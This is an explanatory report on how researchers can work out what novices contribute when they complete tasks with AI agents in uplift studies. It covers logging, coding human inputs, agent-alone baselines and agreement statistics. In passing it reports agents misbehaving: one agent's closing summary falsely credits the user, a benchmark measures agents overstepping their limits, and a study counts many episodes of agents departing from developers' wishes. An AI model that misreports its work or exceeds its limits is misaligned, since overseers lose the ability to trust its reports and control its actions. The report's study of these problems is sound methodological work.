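# Attributing success in human-agent teams from interaction logs

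## Why a team's success does not show who produced it

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Governments and AI companies use such studies to judge, among other things, whether a model would help an untrained person carry out a dangerous task. The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, or arms, give only one arm access to the AI, and score everyone on the same task. Uplift is how much access to the AI improves performance compared with going without it.

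The result is harder to interpret when the AI is an agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, and reads the output. If a novice (someone with little or no training in the task) and an agent finish the task together, the score measures their joint performance. It does not show whether the novice rescued the work at a critical moment or typed one sentence and did nothing more.

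### What the two arms measure

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 human uplift studies. All but one were randomized trials with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one without. The median study had 110 participants, and seven of the 16 aimed at least partly to evaluate worst-case misuse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues call "uplift" a bit of a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain.

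People in the control arm usually have basic internet access to help them, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk. Under the standard, evaluators should also define "novice", which matters because a novice in biology can be experienced with language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) counted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as novices. Of their participants, 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, and some had experience of prompt engineering.

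In a randomized trial, chance alone decides who gets the AI, so the arms should resemble each other on average in everything else, and a difference in success suggests that access caused it. This requires the arms to stay separate, but a control participant can always open a commercial chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for a properly limited claim from such a trial: in a given population, assignment to AI access caused a change of a certain size in some human outcome, compared with a stated alternative, over a stated period. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) split 157 participants evenly between access and control, a design that could support this kind of claim. A claim about the effect of assignment to access does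 not establish what each participant contributed to the result.

With a chatbot, the omission did limited damage, at least on practical tasks, because a chatbot only returns text and the human has to read the advice, decide which parts to trust and carry them out. This protection was never complete, because a participant can paste the chatbot's reply into a question-and-answer task. An agent can carry out the steps itself, so the protection disappears on practical tasks too. The same *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledge that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI interact in ways the framework cannot fully anticipate.

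Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) organized a capture-the-flag competition, described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, in which teams solved security puzzles to find a hidden string called the flag. Entrants ranged from students in a class to experts, and some steered a model by hand while others let an agent run. The organizers could not tell from a correct flag whether the model, the human steering or the division of labor between them had produced it. They therefore required conversation logs and agent records with each submission, and gave no points for a correct answer without a traceable path to it.

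### One turn of an agent session

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex puts information before this message, such as the current permissions and folder, and sends everything to the model. The model returns a summary of its reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

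This cycle is the agent loop. It can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user instead of issuing another command. In Bolin's example, the model reports that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user. The user replies that the diagram is not bad but lacks the bike shed, which starts a new turn.

An interaction log records, in time order, the human's messages and approvals and the agent's actions with their results. Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart to Codex, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The user can reopen a session or copy its history into a new one and take a different path. A researcher studying attribution can use such a copy to attempt a replay, which means restarting a session from a saved point with a human input removed or changed.

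A log can label a message "user" even when no human wrote it. Codex gives this label to its description of the user's computer, and Anthropic's developer kit for Claude Code gives it to the results of tool calls. In an example session from the kit's documentation, the human types one sentence asking the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. Each of these five tool calls returns a "user" message, so counting "user" messages as human input would credit the human with six contributions instead of one.

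Sources also define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from a human message to the agent's reply, while Anthropic's developer documentation uses it for a single pass through the loop. The test-fixing session is one turn by Bolin's definition and four by Anthropic's.

A log can also contain a human instruction that the model no longer receives. When a conversation grows too long, both tools replace older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may not survive. A novice's shrewd advice from the first five minutes could therefore seem influential in the log long after the model had stopped receiving it. Permissions in a log also need careful interpretation, because in one of Claude Code's modes a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions instead of a human.

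### The missing cell

Two things can vary in these experiments, the human and the agent, which gives four combinations.

| | Agent absent | Agent present |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice present** | Control arm: the novice works with ordinary tools such as web search | Agent-assisted arm: the novice works with the agent |
| **Novice absent** | Nobody works on the task, and it stays undone | Agent-alone baseline: the agent works with a minimal operator |

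A two-arm uplift study fills in the top row. Both arms have a novice, so the comparison varies the agent and holds the human fixed. To learn what the human adds, a researcher has to hold the agent fixed and vary the human, by comparing the two cells in the right-hand column.

"Novice absent" can't be quite literal in the bottom-right cell. An agent with no task statement does nothing, so removing the human completely would make that cell a copy of the bottom-left one. Instead, a minimal operator, either a person or a script, supplies only the task statement and keeps the run going. The agent's success rate on the same task under those conditions is the agent-alone baseline.

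Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every study of harmful uplift include three of the four conditions: human alone, AI alone, and human with AI. One reason they give for including AI alone is that it helps expose cases where the human merely passes on the model's output. They also define two ratios from the performance of humans alone (H), the model alone (AI) and the two together (HAI). The uplift ratio is U = HAI / H. The synergy ratio is S = HAI / max(H, AI), which exceeds 1 only when the pair outperforms the better of its two members.

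Invented numbers show how much these can differ. Suppose 10% of the control arm and 60% of the agent-assisted arm finish a task. Access to the agent has raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, and U is 6. Now suppose someone runs the agent with a minimal operator.

- If the agent alone succeeds 60% of the time, the novices on average added nothing that a script could not have supplied, and S is 1.
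- If it succeeds 20% of the time, the novices tripled its success rate, and S is 3.
- If it succeeds 80% of the time, the novices got in the way, and S is 0.75.

The original two-arm study would look identical in all three cases.

An extreme case of the uplift ratio illustrates the same point. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, H is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a novel capability that should receive the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right to me as a warning about access, because people who could not do the task now can. But U is infinite whether the novice did half of the work or none of it.

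### Four roles a novice can play

A human is a trigger if a minimal operator could have played the same part in the team's success. The evidence for this is that the pair succeeds about as often as the agent alone, and that replays still succeed after the researcher removes everything the novice typed beyond the task. A trigger can exchange many messages with the agent without affecting the outcome.

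Other novices unblock the agent without knowing anything about the task, such as when a process hangs or a login page needs a click. When run alone, the agent would tend to fail at the same few stalls, and the pair's logs would contain a short human input at those points, followed immediately by progress. Replacing the novice's input with a canned "continue" in a replay should work just as well.

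This helper is hard to classify because that depends on what the minimal operator is allowed to do. When Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with little guidance in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, they allowed some human oversight to get past hung processes. A novice who restarts a frozen program is a trigger under a rule like that, but would look indispensable under a stricter one. Researchers should settle the rule before they run the baseline.

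A human counts as an essential component when their input makes success much more likely than it would be with the agent alone, and a generic nudge would not have the same effect. Suppose an agent builds a booking page for a tennis club and declares it finished, but the novice notices that two people can reserve the same court at the same hour. If replays usually end in a broken page both without that remark and with "please check your work" in its place, the novice supplied something the run needed. Noticing the problem took some idea of how a tennis court is used, but no programming skill.

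A human can also be a hindrance, lowering the team's chance of success. The sign is a pair that does worse than the agent alone, with logs in which the human overrules a sound step or stops a run that was going well. A study by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, yet the models alone often beat the assisted novices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants were not getting the best out of the models. But participants could choose among several models of differing strength, so part of the gap may come from which model they picked. They were also mainly consulting chatbots, and ignoring a good answer is different from talking an agent out of one.

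How much people took part does not show which of these roles they played, since a person can be essential after one well-informed opening message or get in the way while sending forty. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) points out that an agent that often turns to its human partner may be handing work to the better-placed party, or may be too weak to do the work itself. To tell these apart, the researchers measured what the agent could do alone and built a task where they controlled the human's advantage. Agent and human each had a route to a target, and their starting positions determined whose was shorter. The reverse measure, agent actions per human prompt, has the same weakness. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which tracked this ratio among people developing an AI system, cautions that a rise does not by itself establish what the delegation is worth.

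A group's average success rate also doesn't show what role each person played. If the rate matches the agent-alone baseline, the group might consist entirely of triggers, or half its members might have helped while the other half did as much harm.

### Acting, making a difference and being responsible

"Who did it?" can mean at least three things: who performed the actions, whose input changed the outcome, or who is morally or legally responsible. Interaction logs mostly show who performed the actions. Finding out whose input changed the outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, using replays or agent-alone runs. Neither the logs nor these comparisons can settle who is morally or legally responsible.

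In ordinary use, who makes the decisions already differs from who carries out the actions. In about 400,000 coding sessions by users of all skill levels, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attributes to people roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A tally of actions would miss most of what those people decided. A human's decision may also have made no difference, if the agent would have chosen the same thing.

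People's judgments of causation are influenced by whom they hold responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI chooses to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. When the user also specified the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Yet when participants in that second version estimated how likely the outcome would have been without each party, their answers for the two did not differ significantly. If raters read a log and score how much the novice "caused" the success, their scores will probably partly reflect how responsible they think the novice was.

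The law can hold someone who only triggers an act fully responsible for it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* (2025), a model jury instruction for US federal courts, says that a defendant who willfully causes a criminal act may be guilty without having personally committed it. The instruction does not mention AI, but California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so a finding about whose input changed the outcome could be presented in court as evidence without deciding the case.

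## Recording and coding what the human did

To find out what a novice contributed, a researcher needs a full record of what the novice did and a consistent way of sorting it. Social scientists call this sorting "coding". A coder reads each human input and gives it a label, or code, from a written list of definitions called the codebook. Mistakes in recording or coding carry through to all the later analysis. For example, a researcher can't remove an input in a replay if it is missing from the log.

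### What to record

Agent tools routinely save the human's messages, but people also do a lot besides sending messages. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) studied ten experienced developers using the coding agent GitHub Copilot on unfamiliar code. The researchers used screen recordings to count events such as approving or rejecting an action, undoing a step, stopping the agent and starting a new chat.

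A log for an attribution study should hold at least:

- every message in full, with its attachments and a note of whether a person, the tool or another agent wrote it
- every action the agent proposed, the action the computer then executed, and the result
- approvals and refusals, with the permission settings in force
- interruptions, and what the agent was doing at the time
- edits the human made directly to files
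- restarts and new chats
- attempts the human abandoned
- the time of each entry

Proposed and executed actions need separate log entries because software between the model and the computer can alter a request. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) notes that an invalid request in a log does not alone show whether the software altered it. An agent can also change files through the command line, and a log of only its editing tool would miss those changes. Saving a copy of the files after each action would capture them.

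The agent's account of its own work is a poor substitute for a record of what the human did. Its closing summary can include the words "as you suggested" when the user made no such suggestion. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) recommends showing users the agent's observable actions instead of the narratives it generates, and the same advice suits researchers.

Recording who wrote each message matters more as people hand supervision to other agents. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents raised 125 problems for the user while translating six programs from C to Rust. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, settled 96 of them and passed the other 29 to the user. The human's total depends on whether restarts count as interventions, and either rule is defensible. The 29 include three restarts after timeouts or exhausted limits,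 but leave out four other quick recoveries, some of them restarts of a hanging agent.

The conversation doesn't record edits that people make directly to the files. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. They replayed every file change in order, tagged each line by origin and compared the result with the version the developer saved. About 59% of the lines that agents produced survived. Developers had deleted or overwritten most of the rest, and agents had rewritten some of their own work. Researchers who can monitor a participant's computer can record edits as they happen. *Editrail* (2026), a study of students programming with AI, collected keystrokes, chat messages and test results together, and kept screen recordings to check them against.

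Logs of abandoned attempts tend to be lost. A developer who throws away everything the agent made never saves the session log, so the session is missing from Baumann and colleagues' dataset. They estimate that if 10% of all sessions ended this way and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 66 out of 100. Researchers running an uplift study control the computers, so they can save every log. This is particularly important when a novice starts the agent five times and submits the best result. If only the last session's log survives, it won't show that the novice chose among five results, and the agent will seem to have succeeded on the first try.

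### What the log leaves out

Even a complete log covers only one computer. A participant can phone a friend or ask a chatbot on another device, and the answer then looks in the log like the participant's own idea. Someone also has to install the agent, connect it to a model and set its permissions. If the researchers do this beforehand, the study removes a step at which some novices would have failed.

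Coders can easily mistake text copied from the researchers' task brief for the participant's own words. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) recorded 38 participants using an AI assistant in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event. The assistant was closer to a chatbot than to an agent, since participants usually ran the commands themselves. Their most common strategy was to paste in the whole challenge description with a phrase such as "solve this". A coder who saw only the log might credit the participant with framing the problem clearly, when the organizers had written everything except that short phrase. Coders should therefore keep the brief with the log and compare the participant's messages against it.

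Decisions not to intervene are harder to recover from the log. A novice who watches the agent closely and rightly leaves it alone produces the same log as one who isn't watching. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SWE-Together* by simulating users with a language model. After each agent turn, the model must either stay silent or send one of four kinds of message, so silence is recorded in the log. Researchers could ask real participants at fixed points whether they want to change anything, but asking would itself invite interventions.

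Screen recordings give limited evidence of what the human did. Qiao and colleagues separate time spent watching the agent work from time spent reviewing its changes, and caution that neither measure shows whether the person understood what was on the screen. They also questioned the developers afterwards. One had passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another had passed few but explained the solution well.

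Several of these gaps affect one of the few published accounts of a novice working with a real agent on tasks of this kind. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate, who was also one of the two authors, as she used an open-source hacking agent in training exercises. She had never entered a capture-the-flag competition and had taken only one university course in security, but she had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. Schachner and Wachter describe a "novice-but-skilled" user.

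The study ran for almost a year. The student set up the agent, practiced on five beginner exercises and then attempted five exercises from a national competition, solving four. For comparison, 29 people who had tried the competition exercises reported their times and results. The student finished one exercise in an hour, compared with a survey average of 2.3 hours, but needed seven hours for another that had an average of 1.8. On the seven-hour exercise, the agent could not operate a debugging tool correctly, so she did a calculation by hand. She failed the fifth exercise after ten hours and 20 attempts.

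The study did not test whether the agent could have solved the same four exercises with a minimal operator. The hand calculation, done outside the agent, looks like a real contribution to one success. Schachner's practice on the earlier exercises may also have mattered, though a log of the later sessions would not show it. She kept technical logs and field notes, but the formal coding covered a questionnaire she answered at the end, and Wachter, who had supervised the project, did it alone. The codes include strategic delegation, critical evaluation of the agent's output and overreliance. They suit a study of learning, which this was, but cannot show which input came before which action. The models were also old, mostly Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a current agent may not need help with a debugging tool.

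### A codebook for human input

Each code below has a rule and a borderline case. A message can have more than one code, as in Wu and colleagues' scheme, because people often correct a mistake and ask for something new in the same sentence.

| Code | Rule | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal statement | The human gives the agent its task for the first time. | "Solve this", typed above the researchers' brief, is a goal statement, but the brief is the source of its content. |
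| Goal reformulation | The human changes what the agent should achieve or what counts as finished. | "Use a bar chart instead" is a reformulation if the chart is the product, and steering if the chart is only a way to inspect the data. |
| Steering intervention | The human changes what the agent does next while the goal stays the same. | "Keep going" does not count if the agent simply carries on with its plan. A minimal operator could send it. |
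| Error correction | The human identifies a mistake by the agent or supplies the fix. | "Are you sure?" identifies nothing. It is steering if the agent goes back to check. |
| Information supplied | The human passes on a fact, file or program output without judging the agent's work. | A pasted error message belongs here, even if the agent solves the problem as soon as it reads it. |
| Approval | The human permits an action the agent has proposed. | "Yes, but save a copy first" is an approval and a steering intervention. |
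| Choice among outputs | The human picks one of several results or options. | Picking the option the agent recommended still counts, but the coder notes the recommendation. |

The rule for goal reformulation draws on Baumann and colleagues, who sort users partly by whether they correct how the agent pursues a stable goal or revise the goal itself. They apply this test to whole sessions, but when they label individual messages, their "correction" category includes both changed requirements and factual errors that the user points out. Combining the two works for measuring friction, but an attribution study has to separate them, because a novice who points out an error helps the pair finish the original task, while one who changes the goal may have replaced it with an easier one.

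Error messages need their own coding rule. When a program reports a failure and the novice passes the report on, that counts as information supplied, whether the novice pastes the text or types "it still crashes", because a script could have relayed either. When the program runs without complaint but the novice sees that the result is wrong, that counts as error correction. If a novice pastes an error and adds "I think it's reading last year's file", the message gets both codes, because the addition is a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis should get the same code and a mark that it was wrong, so that the codebook can record cases where a novice misled the agent.

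Participants in Tang and colleagues' competition often relayed commands and output between the assistant and the computer. The median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant replying with its output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected less than 1% of suggested commands. An expert who reviewed some of the logs described these users as essentially an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent that runs its own commands needs fewer such relays, but it still needs them when it cannot access the result, such as on a second computer or a physical instrument.

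The code alone does not show where an idea came from, so each entry also needs a source: the novice, the brief, a program's output or the agent. Before crediting the novice, the coder should search everything the agent displayed earlier, including any summaries of its reasoning. If the agent lists three possible causes of a fault and the novice replies "check the second", the novice has chosen among outputs, but the agent is the source of the idea. If the agent mentioned a cause and dropped it, and the novice brought it back 30 actions later, the agent is still the source. The coder should mark the revival, though, because knowing when to return to an abandoned idea may be useful even to someone who could not have thought of it.

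Tang and colleagues describe a rescue that shows how the codes apply in practice. An autonomous agent had used up its budget trying to run a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. On a second attempt, a person with experience of such problems stepped in three times. The person first turned the agent from running the program to studying its code, which is steering. The person then provided a file that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading, which counts as information supplied. Finally, the person confirmed that the agent had one part right and prompted it to look more widely, which is steering again, unless the message pointed out something the agent had missed. The agent then solved the challenge. Providing the file required another internet connection and perhaps no skill, while redirecting the agent required some idea of how such programs work. The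 codes distinguish these two kinds of help, but they do not show which of the three interventions the agent needed.

### Coding one session

In an invented session, a novice asks an agent to repair a damaged dataset of hourly temperatures from a greenhouse sensor. The agent takes 40 actions. The novice sends four messages and grants all six approvals the tool requests.

| Point in the session | Human input | Code | Source |
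|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Repair this file so that I can plot the temperatures." | Goal statement | Task brief |
| After action 12 | An error message pasted from the plotting program on the novice's own computer | Information supplied | Program output |
| After action 21 | "The dates are day first. 03/04 is 3 April." | Error correction | Novice |
| After action 33 | "I don't need every hour. One average per day is enough." | Goal reformulation | Novice |
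| Six points between actions 3 and 38 | Permission to install software or overwrite a file | Approval | Agent's proposals |

The pasted message contained information the agent could not see, because the plotting program ran on another computer. But the novice did not interpret the message, and anyone who tried to open the file would have received the same text.

The remark about dates counts as error correction because the agent had already made the mistake. It had read 03/04 as March 4 and discarded 25/04 as damaged because there is no 25th month. Its script ran without any error. If the novice had mentioned the date order in the opening message, the same fact would have counted as information supplied. If it had been in the brief, the source would also change, and a minimal operator would have supplied it too. The coder therefore checks the brief and everything the agent had displayed up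 to action 21, and in this session finds no earlier mention of day-month order.

The last message changes what counts as finished. If the study's scoring requires a complete hourly series, the novice may have caused the agent to fail a task it would otherwise have completed. If it requires only a usable plot, the novice has made the task easier, because an average can hide a few missing hours. A coder can record the change without deciding which of these happened, but whoever scores the session has to decide.

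All the approvals get the same code, and the log has no evidence that the novice read any of the requests. It also doesn't show whether the novice was watching during the 34 actions that needed no permission.

### Checking the coders

Another person reading the same session might call the remark about dates information supplied. Researchers test for such differences by having two people code the same material independently and measuring how often they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them, since two coders who both choose the commonest label most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

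κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed share of items on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders mark which of 100 human messages are error corrections. They agree that 15 are and that 75 are not, and each marks five that the other does not. The observed agreement, Po, is 0.90. Each coder marked 20 messages, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

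Now suppose error corrections are rare. The coders agree that one message is an error correction and that 95 are not, and each marks two that the other does not. Raw agreement rises to 96%, but because each coder used the label on only three messages, Pe rises to about 0.94 and kappa drops to 0.31. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, had the same problem with its rarer violations. The inputs that matter most in an attribution study may well be rare, so researchers should publish the raw counts for each code alongside kappa.

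Baumann and colleagues' procedure is a good model. Two people refined the codebook on ten examples until they agreed on all of them, then independently labeled 90 more. They agreed on 80 of the 90 when sorting messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and everything else (kappa 0.83). They agreed less often when sorting whole sessions by type of user (kappa 0.66), a task that includes separating people who correct details from people who change their goals. Goal reformulation may therefore need more practice examples than the other codes.

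Careful coding is slow. In Tang and colleagues' study, one coder labeled all the logs, which contained 2,299 messages, and the whole process took more than 170 hours. After a 21-day break, the coder relabeled 50 of the logs without seeing the earlier labels, and agreement on the labels assigned was 0.74. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, this measures the coder's consistency, and a consistent coder can still make the same mistakes both times.

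Coders should also not know whether the session succeeded. A vague remark looks wiser when the reader knows the agent solved the problem soon afterwards. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents working in teams, four experts labeled transcripts without knowing which model had produced them or how well it had scored.

Language models can label thousands of messages cheaply, but their agreement with human coders is mixed. Baumann and colleagues compared several models with 100 labels that human coders had settled by discussion. When sorting messages into four categories, the best model matched 74% of the labels. They used a cheaper model that matched 67%, because sending each message with the entire conversation before it makes labeling expensive. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help, a model's kappa with human labels on 118 messages ranged from 0.46 to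 0.62 depending on the code. *The Collaboration Tax* reports kappas from 0.51 to 0.73 between a model and the majority of its experts.

Longer logs seem to make coding less reliable. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agreement between models and humans ranged from near-perfect on one kind of violation to no better than chance on others. Rare labels explain part of this, but the disagreements also clustered in runs with exceptionally long logs. The paper suggests that the models lose track of running totals as the log grows. A coder faces a similar demand when deciding whether a novice's idea appeared in the agent's output two hours earlier.

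Qiao and colleagues obtained much higher figures with newer models. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash each coded 380 prompts. The researchers then rewrote the definitions that caused the most disagreement, and the models coded the same prompts again. Their average agreement in this second round was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders. This figure therefore measures agreement among models on the prompts used to tune the codebook, not how well the models would match people on new sessions.

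None of these tests used novices steering an agent through a long task. For now, it makes sense for people to code the human inputs, which are usually few, and for a model to search the agent's long output for earlier appearances of the same ideas. A person can then check each passage the model finds.

### What the CSAW competition found

Xi and colleagues tried to define the human's role in the rules of their competition, part of the annual Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW). In human-in-the-loop entries, people worked with a model throughout. In autonomous entries, people could build, start, stop and watch an agent but could not guide it during a run. Hybrid entries mixed the two, and teams had to document where control passed between human and agent.

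The logs that teams had to submit revealed problems that could not be seen from a correct answer alone. Xi and colleagues identified eight invalid submissions in 2024 and 2025. In one, a script worked through several sound steps and then printed an answer that someone had typed into it in advance. In another, which was supposed to be autonomous, a human had sent the agent a message telling it which weaknesses to look for and how to exploit them. Under the codebook above, that message is a steering intervention with a human source. Without the log, the run would have counted as the agent's own success.

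In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days and 16 challenges.

| Type of entry | Teams | Mean challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |

We cannot conclude from these numbers that agents do better when people mostly leave them alone, or that they do best with a little help. The three hybrid teams solved five, nine and nine challenges, so one more weak team would have lowered their average sharply. The best human-in-the-loop team solved eight, more than either autonomous team.

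Teams also chose their own way of working, and Xi and colleagues warn that those with more security experience and engineering skill probably chose more autonomy. The judges offered bonus credit for autonomous systems, which gave capable teams another reason to build one. The table includes only the 22 of 38 participating teams that had at least one valid solution, so the autonomous average leaves out any team whose agent solved nothing.

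People in human-in-the-loop entries typically ran the tools themselves, while agents in the autonomous entries ran their own. The entries therefore differed in software as well as in the amount of human involvement, and either difference could explain a higher score, even if the teams were equally skilled.

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 48 conversations from the human-in-the-loop entries by how much control the person kept. It classed 29 (60%) as dependent on the AI, 11 as assisted, seven as collaborative and one as independent. Two reviewers checked 15 of the labeled conversations together and agreed with 12 of the labels. If that 80% refers to the level of control, and the levels were as common in the sample as in the full set, kappa would be about 0.64. With only 15 conversations, one changed verdict would move kappa by more than 0.1. Because the reviewers worked together, the check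 also doesn't show how often two people would agree when labeling separately.

An easy challenge can also make a capable person look dependent, because the label describes only how the person behaved on that challenge. Conversations in the dependent group averaged 1.8 rounds, compared with 10.3 in the collaborative group. Some of the short conversations may come from people who had nothing to offer, but others may come from people who asked once, got a working answer and had no reason to continue. Xi and colleagues plan to have the same teams work both with a human in the loop and through an agent, which would hold the team's skill constant while its role changes.

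## Counting interventions and dividing decisions

Once coders have labeled a set of logs, researchers usually want to reduce each session to a few numbers so they can compare novices with one another and with other groups. Some are counts of what the human did, and others are estimates of how many of the session's decisions the human made.

### Simple measures

The invented greenhouse session can illustrate how to calculate these measures. In it, the agent took 40 actions to repair the temperature file, while the novice granted six approvals and sent four messages. The table adds some assumptions about timing and decisions.

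| Measure | Formula | Greenhouse session |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | I = human inputs with any code other than goal statement or approval | 3 |
| Agent actions per human message | R = agent actions / human messages | 40 / 4 = 10 |
| Active human time | T = total time the agent waits for the human, leaving out waits above a set limit | 3 min 20 s |
| Decision share, planning | Dp = human planning decisions / all planning decisions | 3 / 5 = 60% |
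| Decision share, execution | De = human execution decisions / all execution decisions | 1 / 20 = 5% |

The number of interventions depends heavily on the counting rule. The rule above leaves out the goal statement, because a minimal operator would have sent it too. Counting only steering interventions and error corrections would give one intervention instead of three, and adding the approvals would give nine. All of these rules are defensible, so readers learn little from a count unless the study also states its rule.

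Actions per message is easier to compute, but it treats all messages alike. The ratio would still be 10 if the novice's three later messages had all been "keep going".

Active human time is hard to measure because most logs record when a person sent a message but not when they started thinking about it. Baumann and colleagues time whole software development sessions and drop any period of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent does anything. In the greenhouse session, the agent waited 90 seconds before the pasted error message, 14 minutes before the remark about dates and 110 seconds before the request for daily averages. The same limit would drop the 14-minute wait and leave 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If the novice spent those 14 minutes comparing the repaired dates with a calendar rather than taking a break, the rule would remove the most useful part of the session.

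People do sometimes think for that long. In screen recordings of developers using a chat assistant, Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that some spent up to six minutes composing a single query, rereading the instructions and rewriting the question. The formula also misses any time the human spends watching the agent work, which may be most of a long session.

For the decision shares, suppose a coder finds five planning decisions, which concern what to do and what counts as finished. The novice decided that the file should be good enough to plot, that it had to open in the plotting program on the novice's computer, and that daily averages were enough. The agent decided to discard damaged rows instead of estimating the missing values, and to check the result by comparing neighboring hours. The coder also finds 20 execution decisions, such as which software library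 to use. The novice made one of these, deciding to read the dates as day first.

The novice's opening request came from the task brief. If the coder credits that decision to the brief, the novice's planning share falls from 60% to 40%. The novice's execution share depends on how finely the coder divides the agent's work. It is 2.5% if the coder splits the work into 40 decisions and 10% if the coder merges it into ten, although the novice did the same thing in each case.

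A share also gives every decision the same weight. With its original reading of the dates, the agent would have discarded 18 of the 30 days in April as damaged and put 11 of the remaining 12 in the wrong month. The remark that fixed this counts as 5% of the execution decisions, the same as the agent's choice of a name for a temporary file. A coder could weight the decisions differently, but the weights would be guesses about how much each decision changed the outcome.

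### How often developers step in

Most published counts of human input come from software developers working on their own projects. One of the most detailed sources is SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that Baumann and colleagues maintain. They found that users in its Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Users pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Interruptions and pushback together make up half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

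By the same definitions, three of the greenhouse novice's four messages were pushback, which includes both error reports and changes to the requirements. This doesn't show that the novice was unusually assertive, because labeling one message differently would change the rate by 25 percentage points.

The figures for developers are approximate too. A language model did the labeling, and it agreed with the human label on whether a message was pushback for 79 of 100 test messages. Interruptions and pushback together made up 44% of turns in an earlier version of the SWE-chat paper and 50% in the later one. The difference may come from who joined the dataset, which grew from 205 to 707 software projects between the two versions. Within the later data, the rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, so developers may not have become more critical.

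Pushback also varies with the task. It reached 74% in a group of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps. A user can see that a button is in the wrong place without knowing any programming, but a flaw in how a program stores its data may go unnoticed for weeks. A novice may therefore intervene often on one task and rarely on another without any change in skill or attention.

The number of user messages also varies by tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, about 5,800 of them from the first release of SWE-chat. The median session had five user messages in Claude Code, three in the code editor Cursor and one in Codex. At least half of the Codex sessions therefore had no message after the first, so the user could not have intervened by message. Developers may give different tools different jobs, so this does not show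 that Codex needed less help.

Average prompt counts can be misleading. SWE-chat averages roughly 13 prompts per session, far above the median of five for Claude Code in the data from Tang, Chen and colleagues. A few very long sessions probably account for much of the gap. In an uplift study with 30 novices, one participant could easily send 200 messages, so the whole distribution should be published.

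Tang, Chen and colleagues also counted 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. Only 9% of these episodes had a visible resolution. They report that 91% of those resolutions required the user to correct the agent explicitly, but such corrections amount to about 8.5% of all episodes, so the 91% figure is weaker evidence that humans are indispensable than it first appears. The study also included an episode only if the developer had objected to something, so it left out mistakes that the agent noticed and fixed without any objection.

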